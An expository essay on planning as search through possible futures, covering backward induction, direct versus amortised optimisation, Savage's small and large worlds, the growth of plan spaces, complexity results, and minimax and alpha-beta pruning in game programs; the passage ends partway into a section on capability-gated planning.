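# Searching over multi-step plans, and why large-scale strategy is hard to optimise directly

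## Planning as a search through possible futures

Planning, as decision theorists and AI researchers use the word, means choosing what to do by comparing the futures that different actions lead to. The planner lists the available actions, predicts the result of each, repeats the process from each resulting situation, and picks the course that ends best. People do this for small problems every day, and computers do it very well for some board games. A war, an industrial policy or the conduct of a whole life has too many possible futures for anyone to go through, and much of what theorists have written about strategy is about how to choose in such cases. Statisticians, game theorists and AI researchers each met this difficulty and gave different names to the same few ideas.

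### A three-step example

The example comes from the statistician L. J. Savage. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, a book that first appeared in 1954, describes a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, still unbroken, beside it. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away unopened. A rotten egg in the bowl ruins the other five, and then somebody has to decide what to have for breakfast instead; Savage suggests toast or a neighbouring restaurant. Suppose that the cook's partner makes that last decision, that one egg in five is rotten, and that the cook rates breakfasts from 0 to 10. (The numbers and the partner's role are invented here; the eggs are Savage's.)

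A *state*, such as the situation at the start, is a full description of how things stand at one moment, as the planner models it. Breaking the egg into the saucer is an *action*. The *model* is what the planner uses to predict which state follows an action, and this cook's model consists of the one-in-five chance, the belief that one bad egg spoils the lot, and a view of what the partner likes. A state's *branching factor* is the number of continuations from it, which is three at the start and two when the shell cracks and the egg turns out good or rotten. The *horizon* is the number of steps ahead that a plan or search covers. The longest path here contains three choices (use the saucer, tip the egg in anyway, go to the restaurant). A *game tree* is a diagram of every sequence of choices by all the actors, with an outcome at the end of each path. The cook's tree has nine endings, counting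 chance as an actor, as game theorists usually do.

| Path | Ending | Value to the cook |
|---|---|---|
| Bowl, egg good | Six-egg omelette | 10 |
| Bowl, egg rotten, partner picks toast | Toast | 4 |
| Bowl, egg rotten, partner picks restaurant | An expensive breakfast | 1 |
| Throw away unopened | Five-egg omelette | 8 |
| Saucer, egg good, tip it in | Six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | 9 |
| Saucer, egg good, bin it | Five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | 7 |
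| Saucer, egg rotten, bin it | Five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | 7 |
| Saucer, egg rotten, tip it in, toast | Toast, a saucer to wash | 3 |
| Saucer, egg rotten, tip it in, restaurant | An expensive breakfast, a saucer to wash | 0 |

*Backward induction* solves such a tree from its last choices back to its first, assuming that each actor takes their best option. The partner chooses last. If the partner prefers the restaurant, a ruined omelette is worth 1 to the cook, or 0 if there is also a saucer to wash. One step earlier, a cook who has the egg in the saucer tips in a good one (9 against 7) and bins a rotten one (7 against 0). Whether the egg is good is a matter of chance, so the cook averages over the two possibilities. The saucer is worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 7 = 8.6, the bowl 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2, and throwing the egg away at the outset 8, so the cook should use the saucer. If the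 partner preferred toast, the bowl would be worth 8.8 and would be the better choice. The best first move therefore depends on the partner's preference at the last step. A cook who looked only one step ahead could not discover this.

The saucer also shows why the form of a plan matters. A *fixed plan* is a sequence of actions that the planner chooses in advance and follows whatever happens. "Saucer, then tip it in" is worth 7.2 and "saucer, then bin it" is worth 7, both worse than never opening the egg. The plan worth 8.6 is a *contingent plan*, a rule that gives an action for every situation. Here, the rule is to tip the egg in if it is good and bin it if it is rotten. Game theorists call such a rule a strategy, and AI researchers call it a policy. Contingent plans are better to search for, but there are many more of them because each must specify an action for every situation, not just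 for one sequence of events.

Few real trees are small enough to solve to the end. *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing* (Mirrokni, Thain and Vetta, 2018) describes the usual compromise, which Claude Shannon proposed for chess programs in 1950. The player builds a partial tree from the current state, assigns a value to each state at its edge, and works backwards. At every earlier state, the player whose turn it is chooses the move that maximises the immediate payoff plus the value of the next state. If the partial tree covers the whole game, this is ordinary backward induction. Otherwise the values at the edge come from an *evaluation function*, a rule that estimates how good a state is without searching to the end.

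Stopping a search early can lead a player to mispredict an opponent. A player who looks two moves ahead has to treat the opponent as looking only one move ahead, because the opponent's imagined search must fit inside the player's own. The real opponent then looks two moves ahead as well, and may play a move the player didn't expect. Mirrokni and colleagues also cite the psychologist Adriaan de Groot's finding that chess players at every level search in essentially the same way, but stronger players were better at judging positions and at deciding which lines to follow further.

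### Direct and amortised optimisation

De Groot's result suggests that a good deal of skill sits outside the search itself. The AI researcher Beren Millidge gave that division a name in 2022, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortized Optimization*, which he wrote as part of the work of the AI safety company Conjecture. *Direct optimisation* finds an answer by comparing alternatives on the spot, when the problem arises. *Amortised optimisation* answers from a rule that somebody, or some process, has distilled out of many past cases, so that most of the work took place beforehand. Millidge writes his formulas for a problem in statistical inference. For a choice between actions they come down to this:

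Direct: f(x) = argmax over a in A of R(x, a)

Amortised: f(x) = g(x; φ)

Here x is the situation, A is the set of actions being considered, and R(x, a) is the estimated value of taking action a in that situation. "Argmax" picks the action with the highest estimate. In the second line, g is a function with adjustable settings φ. The fitting procedure uses a collection of past situations paired with good answers to look for the φ that minimises the average gap between g's answers and the recorded ones. After that, each new case takes one evaluation of g. The word "amortised" comes from accounting, by way of statistics, and here means that a large initial computation is spread over many later uses.

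The backward induction above was direct optimisation. An experienced cook who breaks every egg into a saucer first, without thinking about probabilities, is using an amortised rule, learned from other people's ruined omelettes. The rule is fast and, under the old conditions, correct. On the invented numbers, it is the best choice as long as the share of rotten eggs is between one in seven and one in two. Above one in two, the cook does better to throw the sixth egg away unopened. With supermarket eggs, of which perhaps one in a hundred is bad, breaking the egg straight into the bowl scores 9.91 on average and using the saucer scores 8.98, so the cook loses nearly a point every morning without anything in the habit revealing it.

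Direct optimisation is therefore limited by computation, and amortised optimisation by the supply of good examples. In Millidge's chess example, a tree-searching program needs only the rules and a very large amount of computation, while a program that relies wholly on a fitted function would have to see millions of games. More computation at the moment of choice lets a direct optimiser search deeper, but the search tree grows exponentially. An amortised optimiser has no guarantee of choosing well in situations far outside its examples. Millidge judged that direct methods excel in narrow, known domains such as board games and struggle where there are very many states and actions, where chance plays a large part, or where much of the situation is hidden. He added that the gap was closing, mostly through systems that combine the methods by using a fitted function to give the search a good starting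 point.

Hybrids of direct and amortised optimisation are so common that it is better to treat the two as ends of a scale than as separate categories. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a commentary from April 2023, makes this amendment, and it seems right. People are also in the middle of the scale. Millidge reads cognitive science research as showing that they act almost entirely from stored responses when a task is familiar or their attention is elsewhere, and can plan step by step when a task is new and matters to them.

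### Why large questions resist direct search

In 2024 L Rudolf L, a writer on AI, discussed the distinction in three essays on AI and wisdom, and applied it to strategy in the third. The essays won the top prize in a contest with 90 entries. AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* lists him as Rudolf Laine and includes a summary and the judges' comments.

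He begins by asking why strategy should depend on distilled experience. Getting large things right is part of what people mean by wisdom, and he has argued that wisdom is largely amortised. Yet planners can also search over large things, and one analyst has drawn an explicit game tree for a war between the United States and China. Meanwhile, many of the best results in machine learning, today's leading amortised technique, come from tiny steps such as predicting the next fragment of a text.

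He answers that direct optimisation always means search, and that a plan for anything big takes several steps in a complex world. The possibilities multiply with each step, and soon there are too many to search. He sees two ways to deal with this problem.

One option is to prune the tree by leaving most branches unexplored and judging the rest without following them to the end. This requires heuristics about which branches are worth exploring and which states are promising. He says these heuristics come from amortised optimisation, as in the Go program AlphaGo, whose search relied on neural networks that had learned from many positions.

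The other approach is to search at a higher level of abstraction, planning over larger units. A government working out its grand strategy thinks about allies, fronts and economies, and leaves the individual divisions to others. This makes the search tree far smaller, but the planner now needs a model of how the larger units behave, and the rules for that aren't given in advance as they are in chess. L Rudolf L thinks there are two ways to get them. The planner can look through history for cases at the same scale, such as conflicts between similar countries, and see what was associated with success, which is a form of amortised optimisation. Or the planner can derive the behaviour of the large units from a good understanding of people, markets, tactics and the logic of games at the smaller scale.

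The argument is weakest on derivation, as he largely concedes. Working out from first principles how an alliance would behave does involve searching over alternatives on the spot. He replies that outside mathematics and well-established fundamental physics, a model always has to be fitted to some histories, so the search still depends on experience through the model. He also admits to some confusion about what skill at modelling is and where people get it. His reply establishes that experience is necessary, but leaves open how much a capable modeller could work out by direct search once the basic facts are in. A good part of the disagreement about the limits of planning is over how much that is.

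The claim about pruning also needs a qualification, because some pruning requires no experience beyond the model. The cook with a rotten egg in the saucer can rule out tipping it in without working out what the partner would choose afterwards, since toast (3) and the restaurant (0) are both worse than the 7 from binning it. Such proofs are useful, but in a large problem they leave far too many options to search, and L Rudolf L's point holds for those.

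The philosopher David Manley, one of the judges, raised a different kind of objection. He was criticising the link between wisdom and amortised optimisation, but his point also applies to strategy. People inherit harmful practices in the same way as useful ones, and he thinks that using an inherited practice wisely, rather than superstitiously, requires deliberate and open reasoning about why it should work in the present case. AI Impacts prints the comment with his advice to read an opposing entry as a counterweight. If Manley is right, a strategist who relies on precedent still has to think directly about whether it applies. L Rudolf L sees the same danger for advanced AI, where he finds few good historical analogues and expects planners to have to fall back on models of other things.

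### Look before you leap

Savage had reached the underlying problem seventy years earlier through pure decision theory. In his system a person chooses among acts, and an act is a function that assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. He accounted for decisions that lead to other decisions by enlarging the acts. Instead of "break into bowl", the list for a cook making an omelette should contain "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast", and a similar act with a restaurant as the fallback. A chain of decisions thus becomes a single choice of a contingent plan. Savage handled gaps in knowledge similarly, by adding states. A cook who is unsure whether one bad egg spoils an omelette considers four states of the world instead of two.

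Both moves are logically sound, and both make the table bigger. Savage contrasted the proverb "Look before you leap", which stands for choosing a whole policy in advance, with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its extreme, the first would require a person to survey every conceivable policy for the rest of their life, in its smallest details and against every unknown state of the world, and settle on one now. He called this "utterly ridiculous" because the task is "not even remotely resembled by human possibility", not because the person might later regret the choice. He thought nobody could even plan a picnic or play a game of chess this way, even after cutting the states and acts down to the narrowest reasonable limits.

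He kept the principle of looking before you leap but limited where it applies. In his account, crossing bridges as one comes to them means artificially confining attention to a *small world*, a problem so limited that one can look before leaping. *Making decisions in large worlds* defines a world as small if it is always feasible to look before you leap, and large if there are bridges that nobody can cross in advance.

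Savage acknowledged that a small world leaves out uncertainty that matters to the decision. In his example, a man named Jones is choosing between a sedan, a convertible and a thousand dollars in cash. The convertible is a good buy only if Jones gets his long holiday somewhere warm, and he would want no car at all if he expected illness in the family. Each outcome that the small world treats as certain is an uncertain prospect in the large one, much as the value at the edge of a partial game tree is a guess about everything beyond it.

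Worse, a small world can be consistent and still mislead. Savage showed that probabilities inferred from a person's choices inside a small world are weighted by how much the prize is worth when each event occurs. To illustrate his formula with invented numbers, suppose that Jones thinks a hot summer and a cool one equally likely, and that a convertible is worth 3 to him in a hot summer and 1 in a cool one. His bets for convertibles would then imply that the probability of a hot summer is 3/(3 + 1), or 75 per cent. The distortion disappears if the prizes are worth the same whatever happens, but checking this requires looking at the large world, which the small one was meant to avoid. Savage thought the risk of being misled was remote, but called the lack of a usable test "ground for caution". He could offer no criteria for choosing a small world and suspected that the choice came down to judgement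 and experience, which is very close to what L Rudolf L would later say about abstraction.

Later writers have disagreed about which problems count as small. The economist Ken Binmore takes Savage's restriction seriously and thinks most modern users of his theory have forgotten it. Yet in a footnote to *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) remarks that a game is a small world "almost by definition", whereas Savage had named chess as a case where looking before leaping is impossible. The two remarks fit together if a world can be large in two separate ways. The rules of chess cover everything that can happen on the board, so the list of futures is complete in principle but far too long to work through. In science, Binmore notes, nobody can even guess which possibilities people will later think worth listing. Strategy between states has both problems, and counting the branches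 measures only the length of the list.

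## How quickly the number of plans grows

A planner with b options at each step has b × b possible plans over two steps and b^d over d steps. Ten options a month make 1,000 possible plans over a quarter and a trillion over a year. The number of steps affects the total much more than the number of options at each step. An eleventh option every month would roughly triple the yearly total, while a thirteenth month would multiply it by ten.

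### Games and positions

The best-known estimate of this kind is for chess. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, took an average of about 30 legal moves per position from de Groot's data on master games. A move by White and a reply by Black therefore give 30 × 30, or roughly 10^3, continuations. A typical game lasted about 40 such pairs before a player resigned, so a complete search from the opening position would cover (10^3)^40 = 10^120 variations. Shannon wrote that a machine examining one variation per microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move, though his figures give about 10^106 years.

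Researchers now usually put the average branching factor at about 35 for chess and 250 for Go. With those averages, a chess game of 80 single moves can unfold in about 10^123 ways, and a Go game of 210 moves in about 10^500.

These are counts of games, and the number of positions is far smaller. Shannon also considered a machine that would look up the right move in a "dictionary" of every possible position, and estimated that it would need about 10^43 entries. He dismissed this as equally impractical, although 10^43 is smaller than the number of variations by a factor of 10^77. There are fewer positions than games because players can reach the same position by making the same moves in many different orders. Noughts and crosses, which is small enough to count exactly, has 255,168 possible games and only 5,478 positions.

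### What uncertainty adds

Most planners want each action to depend on what they have observed so far. Suppose a plan has three steps, with 10 possible actions and 10 possible observations at each step. A fixed plan sets all three actions in advance, so there are 10^3 = 1,000 fixed plans. A contingent plan needs a first action, a second action for each of the 10 possible first observations, and a third for each of the 100 possible pairs of observations. That is 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 choices with 10 options each, so there are 10^111 contingent plans.

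Kaelbling et al. (1998) draw a contingent plan as a "policy tree", which gives a neat way to derive the general formula. A tree for t steps consists of a first action and, for every observation that might follow, a complete tree for the remaining t − 1 steps. With A actions and O observations, the number of trees is therefore

N(t) = A × N(t − 1)^O, starting from N(1) = A.

In the example this gives 10, then 10 × 10^10 = 10^11, then 10 × (10^11)^10 = 10^111. Written out in full, the formula is

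N(t) = A^((O^t − 1)/(O − 1)).

The exponent grows exponentially with the number of steps. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) calls such growth "doubly exponential". (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of planning with an incomplete view of the state.) The paper applies the term to a still larger count, in which the plan may also depend on the planner's own past actions. For the three-step example, that count is 10^10,101. Most of the additional entries are never used, because they cover what to do after actions that the plan never takes.

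Even a single contingent plan soon becomes hard to write down. In the example, a ten-step plan has over a billion entries. In general, the space a plan requires can grow exponentially with the horizon, as *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) notes.

A single planner can find the best plan without going through all 10^111. *Efficient Planning under Uncertainty with Macro-actions* (He, Brunskill and Roy, 2014) describes the usual alternative, a search tree that branches on actions and observations in turn. The tree's size grows as (A × O)^H for a horizon of H steps, so in the example it ends in (10 × 10)^3 = 10^6 histories. Backward induction on this tree then finds the best plan.

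This works because the right action after one history does not depend on what the planner would have done after a different one. The tree contains 1 + 100 + 10,000 = 10,101 decision points, and the planner can settle them one at a time by comparing ten actions at each, which takes about 100,000 comparisons. Listing complete plans would mean combining the ten options at every point with the ten at every other, which gives the earlier figure of 10^10,101. Backward induction adds up the options across decision points instead of multiplying them. However, the number of histories still grows exponentially and reaches 10^20 at ten steps.

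Many contingent plans are also never worth using. Kaelbling et al. illustrate this with an agent facing two closed doors, one hiding a tiger (a penalty of 100) and the other a reward of 10. The agent can open either door or listen, for a penalty of 1, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85 per cent of the time. With three actions and two observations there are 27 contingent plans for two steps, but only five of them are best for some belief about where the tiger is. Over a long horizon the number of possible plans is enormous, but the best plan for an agent that begins with no idea where the tiger is is simply to listen until it has heard two more growls from behind one door than the other, then open the door with fewer growls. If listening is only 65 per cent reliable, the required difference rises to five.

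### What other actors add

If n actors each choose among b options at the same time, a round has b^n joint moves, and d rounds have (b^n)^d = b^(nd) possible sequences. Five actors with ten options each have 10^5 joint moves in one round and 10^50 possible sequences over ten rounds. A single planner with ten options at each step would have to look fifty steps ahead to face that many sequences.

A power that could predict the other four exactly would only need to compare its own 10^10 sequences. Otherwise, it has to prepare for their replies, which can combine in 10^4 ways each round. If each combination counts as one observation in the formula above, the power has 10^10,001 contingent plans for just two rounds.

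Simultaneous moves also complicate backward induction, because no power can tell which option is best until it knows what the others will choose. Game theorists usually look for an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no power would gain by changing only its own. One round can have several equilibria, and the value of every earlier decision then depends on which one the planner expects.

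### Merging states, and the curse of dimensionality

A planner can use the difference between games and positions to save work. If two paths lead to the same state, they have the same future from there, so the planner needs to work out that state's value only once. In the cook's tree, throwing away the egg in the saucer leads to a five-egg omelette and a saucer to wash, whether the egg was good or rotten.

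*Dynamic programming* is backward induction that uses this fact. It computes the value of every state with one step to go, uses those values to compute the value of every state with two steps to go, and so on back to the start. At each step, for every state and every action, it averages over the states that might follow. With S states and A actions, this takes on the order of S × S × A calculations per step, the figure that *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) gives in its survey of such methods. For 1,000 states and ten actions, that is 10^7 calculations. The total grows only in proportion to the number of steps, so a hundred steps take 10^9 calculations, which a modern computer can easily do, even though there are 10^100 sequences of actions over the same period.

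The trouble is that a situation described by n yes-or-no variables has 2^n possible states, which is about a thousand for ten variables and 10^30 for a hundred. Richard Bellman, the mathematician who developed dynamic programming in the 1950s, called this the *curse of dimensionality*, because each variable is one dimension.

If four variables describe each of the five powers (say its army, navy, economy and public support), and each variable has ten levels, there are 10^20 states. Even if every joint move has a certain result, dynamic programming has to examine 10^20 × 10^5 = 10^25 combinations a round. Ten rounds require 10^26, which is far fewer than the 10^50 sequences but still too many to examine. With ten variables for each power there are 10^50 states, as many as there are sequences, and merging sequences that reach the same state may save nothing. Merging therefore saves the most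 when the description is crude, and even four variables are very few for a country.

A second limit is that merging is valid only if the state includes everything in the past that affects the future. If a government's trust in an offer depends on which promises the other side has broken, and in what order, two histories can lead to different states even if they leave the same armies in the same places. Planners who leave out such details can merge more, but they are solving a different problem.

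Partial observation makes merging harder. A planner who cannot see the state has to work with beliefs, each of which assigns a probability to every possible state. There are infinitely many beliefs, and two histories seldom produce exactly the same one. For this reason, He and colleagues distinguish the curse of dimensionality from a *curse of history*, the growth of the tree with the number of steps. They describe problems that have both as "large" and "long". Their example is a robotic helicopter that guards ships in a busy harbour. It has to track many moving boats, can see only part of the harbour at once, and must plan many steps ahead to be in the right place.

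### Sampling instead of listing

A planner with too many states to list can sample them. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, assumed that the planner sees the current state and has a simulator. Given any state and action, the simulator returns a payoff and one next state, drawn at random with the right probabilities. The algorithm tries each of k actions C times from the current state and does the same from every state it reaches, building a tree H levels deep. It then picks an action by backward induction on this tree, averaging over the C samples instead of using exact probabilities.

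The running time is of the order of (kC)^H. It does not depend on the number of states, and the guarantee holds even if there are infinitely many. A small sample gives a poor picture of which states might come next, but the planner needs only their average value, and the precision of an average depends on the sample size and the spread of the values. An opinion poll of a thousand people works for the same reason, even though it leaves out nearly everybody in the country.

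Kearns and colleagues set H using a discount factor γ, a number below 1 by which a payoff is multiplied for every step of delay. The search can stop once the remaining payoffs are too small to affect the choice. Their guarantee requires a huge amount of computation even in a small example. With two actions, payoffs of at most 1 per step, and γ = 0.5, no plan can be worth more than 2. For an allowed error of 0.1, their formulas give H = 9 and C of about 27 million, so (kC)^H is nearly 10^70. If γ is 0.9, later payoffs count for more, and H rises to 86 for the same proportional error.

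These settings are sufficient for the guarantee, but a particular problem may need far less. Kearns and colleagues also describe a variant that takes fewer samples at deeper levels, where errors matter less, and runs in roughly the square root of the original time. This would reduce 10^70 to about 10^35.

They proved, however, that a planner with only a simulator needs, in the worst case, an amount of computation that grows exponentially with the horizon. The proof uses an example in which the planner goes left or right at every step and reaches one of 2^H endings after H steps. One ending, chosen at random, contains all the reward, and nothing along the way hints at which one it is. To find it reliably, the planner has to try on the order of 2^H paths, which is about a billion for thirty steps.

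The argument depends entirely on the absence of hints. In chess, a player who is winning usually has more pieces long before checkmate, and a search can use that. A planner facing a large problem is therefore better off than the treasure hunter to the extent that it can learn something about the final outcome from intermediate states.

### What complexity theorists have proved

The lower bound for sparse sampling applies to planners who know the world only through a simulator. Complexity theorists ask the broader question of how hard planning is when the planner has a complete and correct description of the problem. They sort problems into classes according to how the required time or memory grows with the length of that description. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, set out the classes that matter here:

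- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, such as time proportional to the square or cube of the input's length.
- PSPACE contains those that it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, though perhaps in exponential time.
- EXP contains those that it can solve in exponential time.
- NEXP contains those for which an imaginary machine that always guesses correctly could finish in exponential time.

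Each class includes the ones before it, and a problem is "complete" for a class if it is among the hardest in it.

| Problem | Complete for | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| One planner who sees the state, with every state listed | P | Time grows polynomially with the list |
| Classical planning: known start, certain effects, compact description | PSPACE | Probably exponential time in the worst case |
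| One planner with a partial view of the state | PSPACE | Probably exponential time in the worst case |
| Chess and Go on boards of any size | EXP | Certainly more than polynomial time |
| Two or more cooperating planners with separate views | NEXP | Certainly more than polynomial time, probably more than exponential |

The first and third results come from a 1987 paper by Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis. Bernstein and colleagues extended that work to the result in the last row. These three results hold for a horizon shorter than the number of states. Tom Bylander proved the result for classical planning in 1994. The chess result requires dropping the rule that allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move, and the Go result requires dropping the "superko" rule against repeating any earlier position.

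The table uses "probably" because nobody has proved that P and PSPACE are different, although nearly all complexity theorists believe they are. P and EXP have been proved different, so no polynomial-time method for generalised chess can exist.

Classical planning, in the second row, is harder than the problem in the first row even though it leaves out chance, because its input is written differently. The input in the first row lists every state, while the input in classical planning lists variables and the effects of actions on them. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* points out that such a description can be exponentially shorter. The curse of dimensionality then appears in the time needed to find an answer instead of the length of the input. The plan itself may also be exponentially long. For example, moving a tower of n discs in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is over a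 million for twenty discs.

The result for cooperating planners is the most relevant to organisations. The planners share one goal and can agree on everything beforehand, but once they start, each sees only its own observations. This removes the condition that made backward induction work for a single planner. One planner's best action after a given observation depends on what the other would do in every situation consistent with that observation, so the planners cannot settle their decisions one at a time.

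Bernstein and colleagues prove this by building a planning problem out of a puzzle about covering an enormous grid with tiles that must match their neighbours. Each of two agents learns one location on the grid and must name a tile for it without knowing the other's location. They are sure to avoid a penalty only if both answer from the same correct tiling of the whole grid, so finding a good joint plan is as hard as solving the puzzle. The difficulty remains even if the two agents' observations together reveal the full state. An army whose units cannot talk to each other therefore has a harder planning problem than a single commander with the same information, even though the units all share the same aim.

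### What a worst-case theorem leaves open

These theorems concern the hardest cases in families of problems that grow without limit, so they imply very little about a particular problem. Ordinary chess has one board of fixed size, and a finite dictionary of positions would solve it. Such a dictionary is infeasible because it would need 10^43 entries, not because of any theorem about larger boards.

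A large tree can also have an easy solution. Shannon's example is Nim, in which players take turns removing matches from one of several piles and whoever takes the last match wins. To judge a position, write the size of each pile in binary and count the ones in every column. If all the counts are even, the player about to move loses against perfect play. With piles of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), only the middle column has an odd count, so the player to move can win by reducing the first pile to 1, which makes every count even. The calculation takes a few seconds for piles of any reasonable size, although the number of possible games grows very rapidly as the piles get larger. Shannon mentions that a machine that played Nim perfectly already existed.

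Nim has a hidden regularity that makes search unnecessary. Other problems belong to a family with an easier worst case. The third row of the table covers every kind of partial view, including observations that reveal almost nothing. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) covers only problems whose observations are informative about the hidden state. As the title indicates, planning in these problems takes quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

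The theorems also concern meeting an exact standard. Bernstein and colleagues turn planning into a yes-or-no question by asking whether any plan is worth at least some threshold K. Finding the best plan is at least as hard as answering this question for every K, but a planner who would accept a low K may find a suitable plan quickly. How much worse that plan would be than the best one depends on the problem.

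None of this makes strategy between states easy. Neither the theorems about worst-case difficulty nor the ease of solving Nim shows whether a government can plan a war well. Anyone who claims that a strategic problem is easier than the worst case has to identify the regularity that makes it easier.

### What more computing power buys

The counting formulas also determine how much further a faster computer can look. A computer that can examine N paths reaches a depth of d = log N / log b under full search. Multiplying N by a factor F therefore adds log F / log b steps, however deep the search already was. For a thousandfold gain this gives:

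| Problem | Branching factor | Extra depth from 1,000 times the computing power |
|---|---|---|
| One planner, ten options | 10 | 3 steps |
| Chess | 35 | 1.9 single moves |
| Ten actions and ten observations | 100 | 1.5 steps |
| Go | 250 | 1.3 single moves |
| Five powers, ten options each | 100,000 | 0.6 of a round |

A thousandfold increase in computing power therefore extends the search by about one move by each side in chess, and by less than one round among the five powers. A millionfold increase would double every figure in the last column. If computing power doubled every year, the chess search would extend by one move by one side about every five years, and the five-power search would extend by one round about every seventeen.

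By Shannon's figures, a machine that evaluates one position every microsecond would need about 17 minutes to look three moves ahead for each side, nearly twelve days to look four moves ahead, and about 32 years to look five moves ahead.

The extra depth may still be worth having, because one additional move can reveal a checkmate. The table does not measure how much it would improve play. Its figures are also for a search that follows every branch. Methods such as alpha-beta, which skips branches that provably cannot change the result, lower the effective branching factor, so each later gain in computing power adds more depth. Shannon thought that searching fewer branches was the better way to improve play, writing that "a little selection goes a long way" when variations multiply a thousandfold at every move.

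## Pruning the search with proofs and with learned judgement

A program that follows Shannon's advice to search fewer branches still has to choose which ones to skip. It can prove that some branches won't change its decision, but for the rest it has to rely on judgement. Board games are the best place to study both methods, because the final result shows whether the program chose well.

### Minimax and alpha-beta

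*Minimax* is backward induction for two players with directly opposed interests. Every ending has a single number, which the first player tries to maximise and the opponent tries to minimise. Suppose that the first player has three moves and the opponent has three replies to each:

| Move | Values after the three replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 9, 7 | 6 |
| B | 4, 12, 1 | 1 |
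| C | 8, 5, 10 | 5 |

Minimax examines all nine endings and chooses A, which guarantees at least 6.

*Alpha-beta* finds the same move with less work. Reading from left to right, it first finds that A is worth 6. The first reply to B leads to 4, so the opponent can hold B to 4 or less. If the next reply led to 1,000, the opponent wouldn't play it, and if it led to −1,000, B would only be worse. A is better in either case, so the program drops B without examining the other two replies. The first reply to C leads to 8, so C could still be better than A, but the second leads to 5, so the program drops C as well. It examines only six of the nine endings. The method is named after two bounds that it updates during the search. Alpha is the result the first player can already guarantee, and beta is the limit to which the opponent can already hold the first player. The program abandons a position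 once its value can no longer affect the choice of move.

This proof depends on the players having opposed interests. An opponent with different aims might prefer the reply that gives the first player 12. B would then be the best move, but alpha-beta would have discarded it. States in conflict usually share at least an interest in avoiding mutual ruin, so a planner can't assume that a rival will always choose the move that hurts the planner's side most.

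The saving also depends on the order of the moves. A program that took B first, then C, then A would have to examine all nine endings. If it took A first and always met the opponent's strongest reply first, five would be enough. Plaat (1996), in *Research & Re-search*, gives the general best case for b options and d moves:

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

The brackets round d/2 up and down to a whole number. The formula counts the endings of two contingent plans. One plan guarantees the first player at least a certain value, and the other lets the opponent prevent anything more. Each plan must cover every move by the other side but only one move by its own side at each turn, so it branches at half the levels of the tree. For 35 options and eight moves, each plan has 35^4 = 1,500,625 endings. The plans share one ending, so together they have 3,001,249, compared with about 2.25 trillion in the full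 tree.

Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved in 1975 that no algorithm can establish the value of a uniform tree with fewer leaf evaluations than alpha-beta pruning needs when it examines the best moves first. Real games allow a little more pruning, because different move orders can lead to the same position. Plaat found that using these overlaps could shrink the minimal tree by a factor of at least 1.25 in chess and 2 in checkers.

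Alpha-beta therefore halves the exponent, which lets a program look up to twice as far ahead, but the growth remains exponential. In Plaat's example, a chess computer that evaluates a million positions per second and has two hours for 40 moves can evaluate 180 million positions per move. With that many positions, full minimax could look five single moves ahead, while alpha-beta could look ten ahead in its best case.

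Programs have to guess which moves to try first, because a program that always knew the best move would not need to search. They guess from clues that are quick to compute, such as which moves capture something and which looked best in a shallower search. A bad guess slows the search but never changes the answer, so alpha-beta can safely use unreliable judgement. The methods below give up this guarantee to search much further.

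### Games that programs have solved

If a proof reaches the end of a game, it establishes the result of perfect play. By 1996, according to Plaat, researchers had established this result for nine men's morris, Connect Four and qubic (a three-dimensional version of noughts and crosses).

Checkers followed in 2007, when Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues announced in *Checkers Is Solved* that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The game has about 5 × 10^20 positions, and dozens of computers had worked on the problem almost continuously since 1989. One set of programs built a database of the exact results for all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, while another searched forward from the opening until its lines of play reached positions in the database.

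Takizawa (2023), in *Othello Is Solved*, claims that Othello, which has about 10^28 positions, is also a draw. Takizawa used an existing program's evaluation function to guess which positions a proof would need, then used alpha-beta search to solve more than a billion of them exactly. The claim depends on the correctness of a computation too long to check by hand.

Both proofs are far smaller than the games they settle. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, describes a pruned tree as a certificate that others can verify in time proportional to its size rather than the size of the game. But by Shannon's estimate, chess has about 10^22 times as many positions as checkers, and nobody is close to such a proof for chess.

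### Depth limits and the horizon effect

Chess programs stop searching at a certain depth and apply an evaluation function. Plaat lists the usual ingredients as material, mobility, control of the centre, king safety and pawn structure. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, combined such a function with a very deep search.

The scheme relies on a position's value being closely related to the values of the positions that follow it. Where that relation is weak, searching deeper can even make the program play worse. The scheme can also fail at the edge of the search, where a program may treat a loss it has only delayed as one it has avoided. Suppose a chess program is certain to lose a bishop, worth 3 pawns, within its search depth. It can first sacrifice a pawn, which forces a reply and pushes the loss of the bishop just beyond the last move it examines. The evaluation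 function then returns a loss of 1 instead of 3, so the program gives up the pawn. Two moves later it loses the bishop anyway and is 4 pawns down. Hans Berliner, a chess master and computer scientist, named this the *horizon effect* in the 1970s.

The standard remedy is to continue the search wherever a disruptive move, such as a capture or a check, is pending, and to evaluate only quiet positions. This works well in chess because a few types of move cause most of the disruption. A slower threat can still lie beyond the extended search.

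### Benefits beyond the horizon

A limited search can also miss a good outcome that is too many steps ahead. *Capability-Gated Planning* (Hassoon and Dredze, 2026) studies this problem in scientific research, where some actions are worthless until later ones use them. For example, a biologist learns nothing about a cell by building a microscope, but can then make measurements that weren't possible before.

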